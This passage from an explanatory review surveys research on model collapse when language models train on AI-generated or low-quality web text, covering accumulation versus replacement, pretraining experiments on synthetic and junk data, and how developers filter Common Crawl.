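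When the researchers favoured typical images instead, quality stayed the same or improved, but diversity fell faster. The digits remained readable, but by the tenth generation the model was producing little more than one version of each. A person looking at these images one at a time would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

### What the pure case assumes

All of these results depend on the absence of fresh human data. In the general version of the process that Shumailov and colleagues describe, each dataset can mix the newest model's output with the previous dataset and the original one. Their theorems set the last two shares to zero, as they confirmed in an *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) that fixed a misprint. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* objects that data accumulate on the real web, where new text joins the old instead of replacing it. Even the OPT-125m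 chain used some human writing, since its prompts came from the original Wikipedia text.

The pure case also assumes that everything a model generates goes into the next dataset. In practice, people discard some outputs, and a test can reject code that doesn't run. This selection could remove errors before they spread. But it could also make the loss of information worse, because Alemohammad and colleagues count hand-picking the best-looking images as one of the biases that reduce diversity.

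Finally, the theory describes a single line of models, where each model's AI-generated training data comes only from the model before it. The web contains text from many companies' models, which learned from partly different data, so one model's output may include a rare fact that another has lost. But the models may also share gaps, especially if they all learned from Common Crawl. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that researchers have done little work on the long-term effects of models training on each other's output.

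## Does the damage persist when human data stays in the mix?

On the real web, AI text joins older human writing instead of replacing it. Researchers call the matching training scheme accumulation, in which each model trains on all the earlier data plus its predecessor's output. In most experiments with accumulation, errors level off instead of growing indefinitely. That is much better than training only on AI output, but it still does some damage, because AI text can cancel much of the benefit that more data should bring.

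### Replacement against accumulation

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two schemes in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They began with linear regression because they could calculate the answer exactly. Suppose a program learns to predict a rabbit's weight from d measurements, such as age and length. Real weights follow a linear rule plus random noise with variance σ². The first program fits its rule to T real rabbits. It then generates new weights for the same rabbits, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the next program learns from these generated weights.

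The test error is the average squared gap between a program's predictions and those of the true rule. After n generations it is

replacement: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

accumulation: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)

The first factor is the error of the first program, which saw only real rabbits. Under replacement, each later program inherits all the earlier noise and adds its own. Under accumulation, the data that generation i brings in make up only 1/i of the training set, so their noise moves the fitted rule 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum of these 1/i² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

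The table gives the error as a multiple of the first program's error. In the middle column, each program trains only on its predecessor's output but gets as many examples as it would under accumulation.

| Generation | Replacement | Growing synthetic data only | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The values in the middle column still grow without limit, though very slowly. Larger datasets therefore explain part of accumulation's advantage, and keeping the old data explains the rest.

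However, generation 10 under accumulation has ten times as much data as generation 1, and its error is 55% higher. With ten times as many real rabbits, the error would have fallen to about a tenth of generation 1's, so accumulation leaves it about 15 times as high as real data would.

The team then trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of very simple children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset as large as the original. Under replacement, the loss rose over the generations for every model, and by the eighth generation one was writing phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". Under accumulation, the loss stayed level or fell. Models trained on growing amounts of purely synthetic text got worse, but more slowly than under replacement, as the linear formula predicts.

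These experiments are a fairly gentle test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data were synthetic, and stories in a kindergarten vocabulary have a much shorter tail than the web does. Average loss can also hide damage to the tail. Such damage may have happened in the team's image generators, which trained on photographs of faces. Under accumulation, their output still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. Their test error also kept rising, though much more slowly than under replacement.

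### When each model sees only a sample

Under full accumulation, generation 100 trains on 100 times as much data as generation 1. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) added a third scheme in which all data stay in a growing pool but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size.

They first confirmed the contrast between replacement and accumulation in three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used as evidence of collapse. In one of these, the bell curve with 100 rabbits per generation, accumulation keeps the average variance above 98% of the original however long the chain runs, whereas replacement eventually drives it to zero. Under accumulation, the expected squared error of the mean ends up about 1.64 times its first-generation value, almost exactly the limit from linear regression.

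Kazdan and colleagues tested the third scheme in five settings, including fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 language models and pretraining small models on TinyStories. The loss on real data rose faster than under accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. They describe the decline in performance as "slow and gradual rather than explosive".

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) say in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* that this middle scheme is the closest of the three to real pretraining. They examined what developers have published about the Llama, GPT and Phi models and found that new versions reuse some old data and add newly collected text. Phi-2, for example, kept the code and synthetic textbooks from Phi-1.5 and added filtered web pages. The evidence is thin after 2023, when companies began to publish much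 less.

Real pretraining differs from the experiment in ways that probably slow the decline. Datasets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama to 15 trillion for the third. People keep writing new text, and developers filter the pool instead of sampling it at random. But a developer who favours recent pages gets more AI text than a random sample would contain.

When each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the pool, later models are also likely to miss rare facts. Suppose the rabbit breeder's remark about an unusual breed appears in one of the first 1,000 documents, and no model ever reproduces it. By generation 10, the pool has 10,000 documents, only one of which contains the remark. Training on the whole pool would include it, but a random sample of 1,000 documents has only a 10% chance of including it.

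The amount of human data matters as well as its share. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding a modest number of synthetic ones reduced the loss. With more than 1,024, synthetic examples almost always increased it, and a purely real dataset could outperform a mixture with ten times as many real examples. The synthetic examples came from a model trained on the same real dataset, so they added little new information.

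### A small but constant share

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) proved a result that sounds much worse. Even if only one training example in 1,000 is synthetic, making the training set larger can stop improving performance.

The proof concerns regression, the same kind of problem as predicting rabbits' weights. It assumes that a constant share p of the examples follows a wrong rule, that this rule never improves, and that the learner can't tell the two kinds of example apart. In the simplest case, a learner with unlimited data settles on a weighted average of the true rule and the wrong one. Its squared error can't fall below

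p² × c²

where c² is the squared error of the synthetic source. If the source overestimates every rabbit by 100 grams and supplies 0.1% of the data, the learner ends up 0.1 grams too high. If the source supplies 24%, the learner ends up 24 grams too high. Extra data in the same proportions won't correct either error.

With 0.1% AI text, the floor is one millionth of the source's own squared error, and a model approaching it still improves, though by less and less, so this result doesn't prove that such a small share ruins a model. When the random variation in real weights is as large as the source's error, ordinary sampling error stays above the floor until the learner has about a million examples for every number it must estimate. With 24% AI text, sampling error falls below the floor at about 17 examples per number. The theorem is therefore much more relevant to the amounts of AI text now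 on the web than to the 0.1% that made it famous.

The argument in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) works for any share of synthetic data that stays constant as the dataset grows, so 0.1% is not a threshold. The preprint's abstract used 1% as its example.

A result in *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) appears to contradict the theorem. The paper studies a simple language model that estimates the probability of each next token by counting. In every generation, a share α of the training data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the previous model. The paper proves that the error falls to zero if α stays above some fixed minimum and the datasets keep growing, even though the model can't tell which text is human.

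In both results, a model inherits p² times its source's squared error. In Dohmatob and colleagues' theorem, the source never improves, so the inherited error sets a permanent floor on the model's error. But in Bakshi and Chakraborty's result, the source is the previous model, which improves as datasets grow, so each model inherits less error than the one before.

The web has some of both. Better models write many of the newer pages, but the output of 2023 chatbots is still online. Models may also share faults that don't shrink as they improve, such as the preference for typical phrasing that comes from sampling at a low temperature. So there is probably some floor, but its height is unknown.

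If the datasets stop growing, fresh human text limits the damage without removing it. With n examples per generation, the error settles at

first model's error / [1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)²]

For large datasets, this puts the final error 6% above the first model's if AI text makes up 24% of the data, and 33% above it if AI text makes up half. At 90% AI text, the error is about five times the first model's, and at 99% it is about 50 times.

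*The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026) reports research suggesting that even tiny amounts of human data may stop AI from degrading itself. In the counting model, with a million examples per generation, 1% human data cuts the final error from a million times the first model's to about 50 times. That prevents total collapse, but staying close to the first model's quality takes far more human data.

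Bakshi and Chakraborty also showed that accumulation alone can't make later models better than the first one. To improve on it, they need fresh human data, although the human share can shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly enough and the datasets grow fast enough. For example, the share could fall in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of generations, while the datasets grow in proportion to t². But Bakshi and Chakraborty measure error by adding up squared differences in probability, so losing a word that occurs once in 1,000 tokens barely changes the total.

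Developers could also change how models learn from the mixture. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that tested a loss function giving less weight to tokens the model already predicts with great confidence. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as large a share of synthetic data before they showed signs of collapse, so the method delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

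### Models that learn from one another

Vu and colleagues analysed a group of companies that each have private data, share some public data, and train on a common pool of everyone's output. If one company has good data on rabbits and another on goats, the rabbit company's model can learn about goats from the goat company's output without access to its private data. In the linear version of the theory, errors caused by gaps in one company's data can gradually disappear.

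The drawback is that the models become more alike. Experiments with language models showed both effects. The analysis leaves out new human text, so it may overstate how much the models converge.

According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), whether a model in such a network collapses depends on where its data originally came from. It collapses if it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model that has no stable source. A model that trains entirely on AI text can avoid collapse if that text comes from a model that has a stable source. So a label saying that a model wrote a document isn't enough to predict the harm.

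There is some evidence that using a variety of source models helps. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) found a benefit from having different models in the system. Wang's *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) found a small benefit in 1,088 training runs with GPT-2. When all the training text was synthetic, drawing it from several models instead of one reduced perplexity by about 2 points, a result that barely passed a one-sided significance test. The benefit disappeared when half the text was synthetic. In these runs, the share of AI text mattered more than the number of models that produced it.

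Wang's main contribution is a theory that treats AI text like an infectious disease. Training corpora and models are two populations that infect each other. Contamination dies out if its reproduction number is below 1 and persists if it is above 1:

R₀ = √[β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M))]

Here β is the rate at which contamination spreads into data (D) or models (M), γ is the rate at which people clean the data or retrain the models, and μ is the rate at which either goes out of use. Wang's optimistic, baseline and pessimistic scenarios give values of 1.10, 2.62 and 6.63.

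Wang makes clear that these numbers are illustrations. The cleaning rate for data, for instance, comes from multiplying a detector's success rate of about 85% by a guess that 12% of platforms use one. In the theory, a corpus is also infected once it has enough AI text to harm a model, but how much that is isn't established. A reproduction number above 1 is a reason to expect AI text to stay in training corpora, but estimating the size of the harm requires other evidence.

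*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) asks whether a learner can still succeed when its own mistakes come back to it as examples. In the paper's game, an opponent chooses a hidden language and reveals valid sentences one at a time. The opponent may also replay anything the learner has produced, including errors. The learner wins if, from some point on, all its sentences are valid and new.

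Replay does no harm if a fixed number of examples is enough for every language the opponent could choose, because the learner can restrict its own output at first and ignore examples that match that output. It then needs no more examples than it would without replay. If the number of examples needed varies from language to language, replay can make winning impossible for some infinite collections of languages.

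In a harder version, the learner has to name a whole language instead of producing single sentences. The opponent can then replay any sentence from any language the learner has named, much as the public can draw any text from a released model. This replay can defeat the learner even when there are only finitely many possible languages.

This supports efforts to label or recognise AI output, since a learner that can set aside its own sentences is often safe. It is weaker evidence about the actual web, where nobody picks pages to confuse the learner as much as possible. The game also ignores variety, so a learner could win by producing endless valid sentences about one breed of rabbit.

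### The dispute over the word "collapse"

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers define model collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in the 28 papers they read for *Position*. Three define it as a rise in average loss, whether any rise, a catastrophic one or one without limit. Four others define it as the disappearance of rare data, the loss of all variety, the blurring of distinct groups or the appearance of invented material. The last defines it as a change in the scaling laws.

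Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define collapse differently. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not, because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, above all the deletion of older data. They quote a 2023 *Scientific American* article warning that AI text, "even in small quantities, eventually becomes poisonous to the model being trained". They think average loss is unlikely to rise catastrophically or without limit, because real developers use growing datasets of improving quality that still contain old human text. Schaeffer also helped write both of the accumulation papers discussed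 above, which doesn't affect the proofs but is a reason to look for other judgements of which conditions are realistic. Vu and colleagues, at a different university, also call replacing older data impractical.

The best reply is that a model can lose a great deal without becoming useless. Shumailov and colleagues originally used "model collapse" to mean the disappearance of the tails of the data distribution, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect some real tail data to be lost. Under the strong-collapse theorem, even when error is bounded, a developer may pay for ten times as much data and gain almost nothing. Both points apply even if developers keep the older web data.

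Averages can also mislead. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the probable outcome of a single sequence of models matters more than the average over many, because a developer trains only one. For the bell curve under replacement, for example, the average variance can hold steady while almost every sequence collapses. The objection to relying on average loss is sound, but it doesn't justify the predictions that assume replacement.

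The case that keeping human data in the mix prevents models from becoming useless is therefore much stronger than the case that it prevents the loss of rare material. Most of the theory on accumulation concerns average error. In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work connecting the other kinds of collapse, including the loss of tails, to whether old data stay in the mix.

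## What happens when language models are pretrained on AI text or junk?

Theory suggests that AI text in the training data keeps a model's error from falling below a certain level. To find out how high that level is for real language models, researchers pretrain models on different data and compare the results. They have tried text that a model wrote on request, unfiltered web pages, random letters and viral social-media posts. Almost no one has separately tested the AI text that people publish on the web.

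### Rewritten pages and generated textbooks

The largest of these experiments comes from Meta. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens of text. Their natural data were English pages from Common Crawl with no quality filter. They used these pages and a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to make three kinds of synthetic data:

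- rewrites of the pages in clear, Wikipedia-like English
- rewrites of the pages as questions and answers
- new textbook chapters on topics suggested by keywords from the pages

A rewrite of the breeder's page about weaning would keep most of her facts, but a textbook chapter written by Mistral would contain whatever the model had learned about weaning, right or wrong.

The team trained models on web text alone, on each kind of synthetic data alone, and on mixtures that were one-third or two-thirds synthetic. They then measured each model's loss on varied English text it hadn't seen.

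At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was noticeably worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds textbooks stayed behind.

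A fivefold speed-up can correspond to a small difference in loss. Kang and colleagues found that, for a model of fixed size, the loss follows

loss = B / D^β + E

where D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and B and β come from fitting the curve to the results. The curve is nearly flat when D is large. If the loss is 0.1 above E and β is 0.3, for example, five times as much data lowers it by only about 0.04. A mixture that is better by 0.04 therefore counts as five times as fast. The saving is still real for a developer who would otherwise have to find five times as much text.

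The team also extrapolated from small models to estimate the loss floor E for models of unlimited size. Web text alone had the highest projected floor of all the datasets, and the mixture with one-third Wikipedia-like rewrites had the lowest. This conflicts with Dohmatob and colleagues' theorem on strong collapse, according to which a constant share of synthetic data should raise the floor.

One possible explanation is that the theorem assumes the real training examples follow the same rule as the test examples. Raw web pages are full of advertisements and keyword lists, so rewriting them may bring them closer to the test text. But raw Common Crawl's word frequencies were the closest to the test text's, which doesn't support the simplest version of this idea. The synthetic data had a slightly narrower vocabulary, as collapse theory predicts, yet adding some of it still helped.

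Kang and colleagues say the textbook results show patterns that collapse theory predicts. That fits the results of training on textbooks alone and on the two-thirds mixture, but not on the one-third mixture, which eventually beat web text. The one-third mixture's advantage seemed to shrink as models got larger. In a finer search over ten shares, the best share of Wikipedia-like rewrites was consistently about 30%, whereas small models with little data often did best with less than 5% textbooks.

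A more capable generator didn't always produce better training data. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were more useful than those by a 3-billion-parameter version. But the 70-billion-parameter version did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one, and its Wikipedia-like rewrites were worse. So AI text on the web may not become better training material just because chatbots improve.

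The experiment covered only one generation. New models were trained on text generated by Mistral, but their own output was not used to train further models. The experiment therefore could not have shown damage that builds up over successive generations.

The synthetic data were also unlike most slop. The team chose the prompts, knew the exact share of synthetic text, and had a source page for every rewrite. Mass-produced articles probably resemble the textbooks more than the rewrites, since people often generate them from little more than a keyword. Because the comparison was with unfiltered pages, ordinary filtering might have achieved part of what rewriting did.

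### Crawls from before and after ChatGPT

An older comparison used whatever AI text Common Crawl had happened to collect. In 2024, the AI company Hugging Face trained two models on each of 96 crawls, as described in *FineWeb*, its online account of the dataset it released under that name. Each model had 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on 27 billion tokens drawn at random from one crawl, after basic filtering and the removal of near-copies. The company then averaged the benchmark results for each crawl.

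Some crawls produced much worse models than others. The team looked for causes, including changes in the most common web addresses and leaked benchmark questions, but found no conclusive explanation. Models trained on the last few crawls did well, so AI text may have been helping. To estimate how much AI text each crawl contained, the team counted seven expressions that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "certainly!". Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply.

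Hugging Face concluded only that AI text didn't seem to do drastic harm. Its measure of AI text was crude, because it relied on phrases that people also use and that much AI text doesn't contain. The team also warned that the result might not hold for much larger training runs.

The crawls also contained little AI text. The newest is from April 2024, and the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues found imply that about 7% of web pages had AI text then. The large, unexplained differences between crawls could easily hide a modest effect.

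Crawls from different years also differ in other ways. Thomas and colleagues found that documents in three corpora built from Common Crawl have become longer over the years, and that their topics and grammar have shifted. They also found that a model's performance drops more when the test text is newer than its training data than when the test text is older. A benchmark from 2020 is newer than a 2014 crawl but older than a 2024 one, so this effect could favour models trained on recent crawls and hide some harm from AI text.

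Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing versions of the same dataset with and without AI text. Barbaro, Dyka and Palumbo did this with FineWeb, using UncovAI's detector. They compared models trained on a version that included AI text, one without the text the detector flagged, and one without some of the human text. AI text seemed to make the models worse, and a model trained on a smaller amount of human text did better.

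This experiment gives more direct evidence about AI text from the web than the comparison of crawls does, and it supports the opposite conclusion. But the pages a detector flags aren't a random sample. AI text is especially common on .com sites, so removing it may also remove a lot of sales copy. A fair control would remove human-written pages of the same kinds in the same proportions. Without that control, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of the pages' subject and purpose.

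### Unfiltered web text and random strings

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether developers need to remove low-quality text at all. They drew a random pool of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl pages collected before 2023 and made five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter kept about half the text and the strictest kept 2.1%.

They trained models of several sizes on each version, usually going over the same text many times. To find the best result each dataset could give, however much computing power it took, they kept adding parameters and training steps until the results levelled off or they ran out of compute. They measured average loss on three collections: filtered web text, educational web pages and synthetic educational text.

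The unfiltered pool gave the worst results with little computing power, but with enough, it beat all five filtered versions for models of 330 million parameters or more, even though the test collections were fairly clean. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of doing better when trained on the pool than on four of the five filtered versions.

Filtering removes useful text along with the junk, and that loss matters more when a model can train on all the data many times. The strictest filter left about 14 million tokens, roughly a hundred books' worth. After enough passes, a large model has little left to learn from that text, while the unfiltered pool still has other material.

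The team then added two kinds of junk to the pool. The first was random strings made from 10,000 invented "words" of three to eight letters. The second was additional web pages with their words in random order, in amounts up to eight times the size of the pool. Both kinds hurt small models, but as models grew, the random strings did less harm and the scrambled pages began to help. At 330 million parameters, models trained on every mixture with scrambled pages except the largest eventually did better than models trained on the pool alone.

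Scrambled pages can help because they still show which words occur together. If "Angora" and "brushing" often appear on the same page, a model can learn that they are related even when the sentences make no sense.

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process junk in parts of the network that don't interfere with the parts it uses for good text, while a small model doesn't have enough room. They proved a version of this for a simple linear model. The data come from several tasks that the model can tell apart by their inputs, and the model can represent at most r patterns. Its lowest possible error is

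unavoidable noise + σ²(r+1) + σ²(r+2) + ...

where the σ² terms measure the importance of the patterns, from largest to smallest. A pattern's importance depends partly on how common it is. Suppose there are three patterns with σ² values of 9, 4 and 1, and the second is junk. A model with room for two learns the first pattern and the junk but misses the third, which is useful and rare. A model with room for three learns everything, and the junk costs it nothing.

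Another result supports this explanation. A model trained with scrambled pages lost its advantage when predicting the first token of a normal document, where no earlier text indicates whether the document is scrambled.

The same reasoning suggests that junk would do harm when the model has no sign that it is wrong. An example is a page that reads like a good encyclopaedia entry but names the wrong breed as tolerant of damp. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn a falsehood if it saw enough pages like this, but they didn't train any models on plausible falsehoods. They used a language model to compare web pages with questions from four subjects in the MMLU benchmark, and found that pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one.

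That check and all the training runs used pages from before 2023, which contain very little AI text. Mohri and colleagues say it is unclear whether more AI text would be harmful. Fluent text with invented details is more like a plausible falsehood than a random string, so a model's tolerance for gibberish is weak evidence that it would tolerate slop.

The runs were also small. The team repeated the comparison with pools of up to 10 billion tokens, though only against one fairly strict filter. For a model with a billion parameters, the unfiltered text began to outperform the filtered text after about one pass through the smallest pool, three passes through a pool of 2 billion tokens, and ten passes through the largest.

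From this trend, the researchers predict that training on a full archive of 240 trillion tokens would give better results than training on its filtered version once training uses about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs to date. They expect filtering to remain important as long as computing power is limited.

*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data (2025)* reports a similar tolerance in GPT-2 models. Adding incorrect text to the training data only slightly raised the loss on clean text, provided that the models still saw as much clean text as before. If the training budget is fixed, however, adding junk reduces the amount of better text a model sees.

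### Junk posts and "brain rot"

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They further trained four chat models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on real posts from Twitter (now X) dated 2021 to 2023, so they tested social-media junk rather than AI text.

The researchers defined junk in two ways. The first definition covered short, popular posts, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, shares and replies. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. The second definition covered superficial or sensational posts, as labeled by a language model. Its labels agreed with those of graduate students 76% of the time.

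Each model was trained on about 1.2 million tokens of posts and then on 5,000 examples of following instructions. The table shows Llama 3 8B's scores, out of 100, on school science questions that it had to reason through and on finding information in long texts.

| Share of junk | Science, short popular posts | Long texts, short popular posts | Science, sensational posts | Long texts, sensational posts |
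|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Short popular posts did more harm as their share rose. Sensational posts made little difference until they were the only posts in the mixture. The model scored 77.2 on science and 93.9 on long texts without any training on posts. Training on even the long posts that nobody had reacted to lowered its science score by about five points.

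Most of the wrong answers on science came from skipped reasoning. After training on short popular posts, the model gave no reasoning in 84% of its failures. Even extra training on 50,000 instruction examples, which contained almost five times as many tokens as the junk, repaired only part of the damage and left the model far below its original level.

Mohri and colleagues trained new models on data that contained junk throughout. Xing and colleagues trained finished models further on posts alone, at a stage when a small amount of text can have a large effect. Llama 3 had already trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten million times as many as the posts contained. The posts probably changed how the model answered more than what it knew, although Xing and colleagues take its incomplete recovery as a sign of deeper damage.

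The two teams also measured different things. A model that starts answering too briefly can score very badly on reasoning questions and still predict ordinary web text almost as well as before. Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on how well models predicted text, so they could have missed this sort of harm.

When Xing and colleagues mixed 20% junk with 80% other posts, scores on both tasks stayed within about a point of those for the junk-free mixture. This is much closer to what Mohri and colleagues found. Together, the results suggest that junk does the most harm when a model is trained on little else, especially late in training. Pretraining data normally mixes AI pages with a great deal of other text. A developer who updated a finished model using only recent social-media posts would take a larger risk, but Xing and colleagues say their findings may not apply to other platforms.

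### The argument from continued progress

Language models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, while the AI share of web pages rose to about 24%. This is strong evidence against the most alarming predictions, because if even small quantities of AI text badly damaged models, developers would have had great difficulty producing better ones from recent web data.

Newer models can be better than older ones even if AI text harms training, since cleaner data might have improved them more. Suppose better methods triple what a developer gets from each page, while AI text makes the average page half as useful. The developer still gets 1.5 times as much from each page, so the new model is better than the old one, but without the AI text the gain would have been threefold.

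Improvements in algorithms, filters and post-training could all have hidden a loss of this kind. Post-training makes the comparison especially difficult, because it can raise scores on reasoning and coding tasks even if pretraining taught the model fewer rare facts.

Models also probably trained on much less AI text than the figure for the whole web suggests, perhaps only about 2% of their data if it covered the years since 2013 evenly. Success with such a corpus would be weak evidence that training would also succeed on one drawn mostly from 2026.

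No public experiment has compared frontier-scale models trained with and without AI text found on the web. Kang and colleagues' largest runs used 200 billion tokens, at most 2% of the text that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, and they generated their synthetic data specifically for their experiments. They say the trends they found need testing on models with more than 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens.

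A full-size test would require a company to pay for a second training run that yields no product. Training pairs of smaller models at several sizes would cost much less and would show whether the harm grows or shrinks with model size, though predictions for frontier models would still be extrapolations.

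## How do developers keep low-value text out of training data?

Developers discard most web text before they train a model, but they usually choose pages by how the text reads, not by who wrote it. Their filters are good at removing spam and broken pages but less suited to removing AI text, because language models easily produce the clear, explanatory prose that the filters keep.

### One pipeline, step by step

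Pipelines for Common Crawl differ in detail but share much the same design, according to *FLUX* (2026). *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes one and gives the share of text removed at each step. The pipeline started with 200 billion documents, all from before 2023, and produced a dataset called DCLM-Baseline.

| After this step | Share of documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 100% |
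| Language filter and other rules | 19.9% |
| Removal of near-copies | 13.7% |
| Quality classifier | 1.4% |

By length, DCLM-Baseline keeps 3.8 trillion of the original 240 trillion tokens, or about 1.6%.

Hugging Face found that extracting text from the raw pages gave much better results than using Common Crawl's ready-made plain text. For one 2019 crawl, the ready-made text came to about 254 billion tokens and the newly extracted text to about 200 billion. Much of the difference was menus and other boilerplate. *RefinedGAW* (2026) reports that, for 58% of 1.88 billion captures of German academic pages, extraction failed or produced no more than 300 characters.

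Li and colleagues used a language filter to keep only English, which removed about half of the documents in DCLM's pool. Other rules remove pages with blocklisted addresses, very short pages and pages that repeat themselves, such as one that lists "cheap rabbit hutch" 200 times. Such rules can easily remove too much. An older dataset, C4, keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark. Penedo and colleagues found that this rule alone removes about 30% of the tokens, so for FineWeb they chose a milder version that drops a document only if very few of its lines end that way.

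To find near-copies, FineWeb's program converts each document's runs of five words into 112 numbers, arranged in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as copies if all eight numbers match in any group. If s is the similarity of the two documents, the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The program matches documents that are 85% alike 98.8% of the time, documents that are 75% alike 77% of the time, and documents that are 40% alike less than 1% of the time. It would therefore keep a hundred AI articles about weaning if each had its own wording.

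Removing more duplicate text doesn't always help. Penedo and colleagues first searched for duplicates across all 96 web crawls at once, which removed as much as 90% of the text in the oldest crawls. In the 2013 crawl they examined, the text they kept was worse than the text they removed. They switched to searching within each crawl separately.

In the last and strictest step, Li and colleagues trained a classifier called fastText on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. The classifier scores a page by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, and they kept the top 10%. A model trained on the selected pages scored 35.7 on a set of 22 tasks when the good examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they came from popular explanations on Reddit and a dataset called OpenHermes 2.5. On this scale, 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect.

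*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers for training chatbots, is synthetic. One of the most successful public filters therefore selects web pages partly by how closely their wording resembles a chatbot's answers. IBM's dataset *GneissWeb* uses the same classifier and another whose good examples also included synthetic text.

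FineWeb-Edu filters pages with a classifier trained on Llama 3's ratings of 500,000 pages on a scale from 0 to 5. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3, the chosen cut-off, removed 92% of FineWeb. A stricter cut-off improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but made them much worse on two tests of everyday common sense.

*SmolLM2* (2025) describes the text kept by DCLM's filter as more conversational and the text kept by FineWeb-Edu's as more educational. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM nearly matched the better dataset on several tests, so a developer can combine filters to recover some variety.

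### Pollution without chatbots

The web was already full of text that developers didn't want before chatbot writing became common. Li and colleagues discarded more than 98% of a pool of web text that predates almost all chatbot writing.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, give a more extreme example. They sampled 1% of the Chinese text in six Common Crawl snapshots and used a program to find the most frequent character strings. A language model then used search results to sort the strings by subject. The table shows the share of strings with at least three Chinese characters that they counted as pollution, a category that includes adult content, gambling, gaming, video sites and meaningless fragments.

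| Year of snapshot | All pollution | Adult content |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35.4% | 24.7% |
| 2022 | 61.9% | 54.5% |
| 2023 | 62.9% | 55.9% |
| 2024 | 34.8% | 28.0% |
| 2025 | 38.0% | 30.5% |
| 2026 | 79.5% | 68.7% |

Chatbots can't explain the levels in 2021 and 2022, and pollution fell in 2024 while AI text was spreading. The figures probably overstate the share of polluted pages, because spam repeats the same phrases. They are also based on the subject of the text rather than its author, so AI may have written some of the spam in 2026.

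Ordinary curation works well against this kind of material. The same audit found pollution ranging from 0.5% to 83.4% across 11 open Chinese corpora. The five cleanest, all below 1%, relied on trusted sources, quality filters or collection specifically for Chinese. A filter can learn the vocabulary typical of gambling pages, but a competent AI article about rabbits has no such recognisable vocabulary.

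### Do the filters catch AI text?

Thomas and colleagues' finding that AI text in FineWeb rose after 2022 shows that a good deal gets through. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) helps explain why. The researchers had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas they checked.

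About 6% to 7% of the documents failed the filter before the rewrite but passed afterward. That is a large change for a filter that normally keeps only about 8% of the text.

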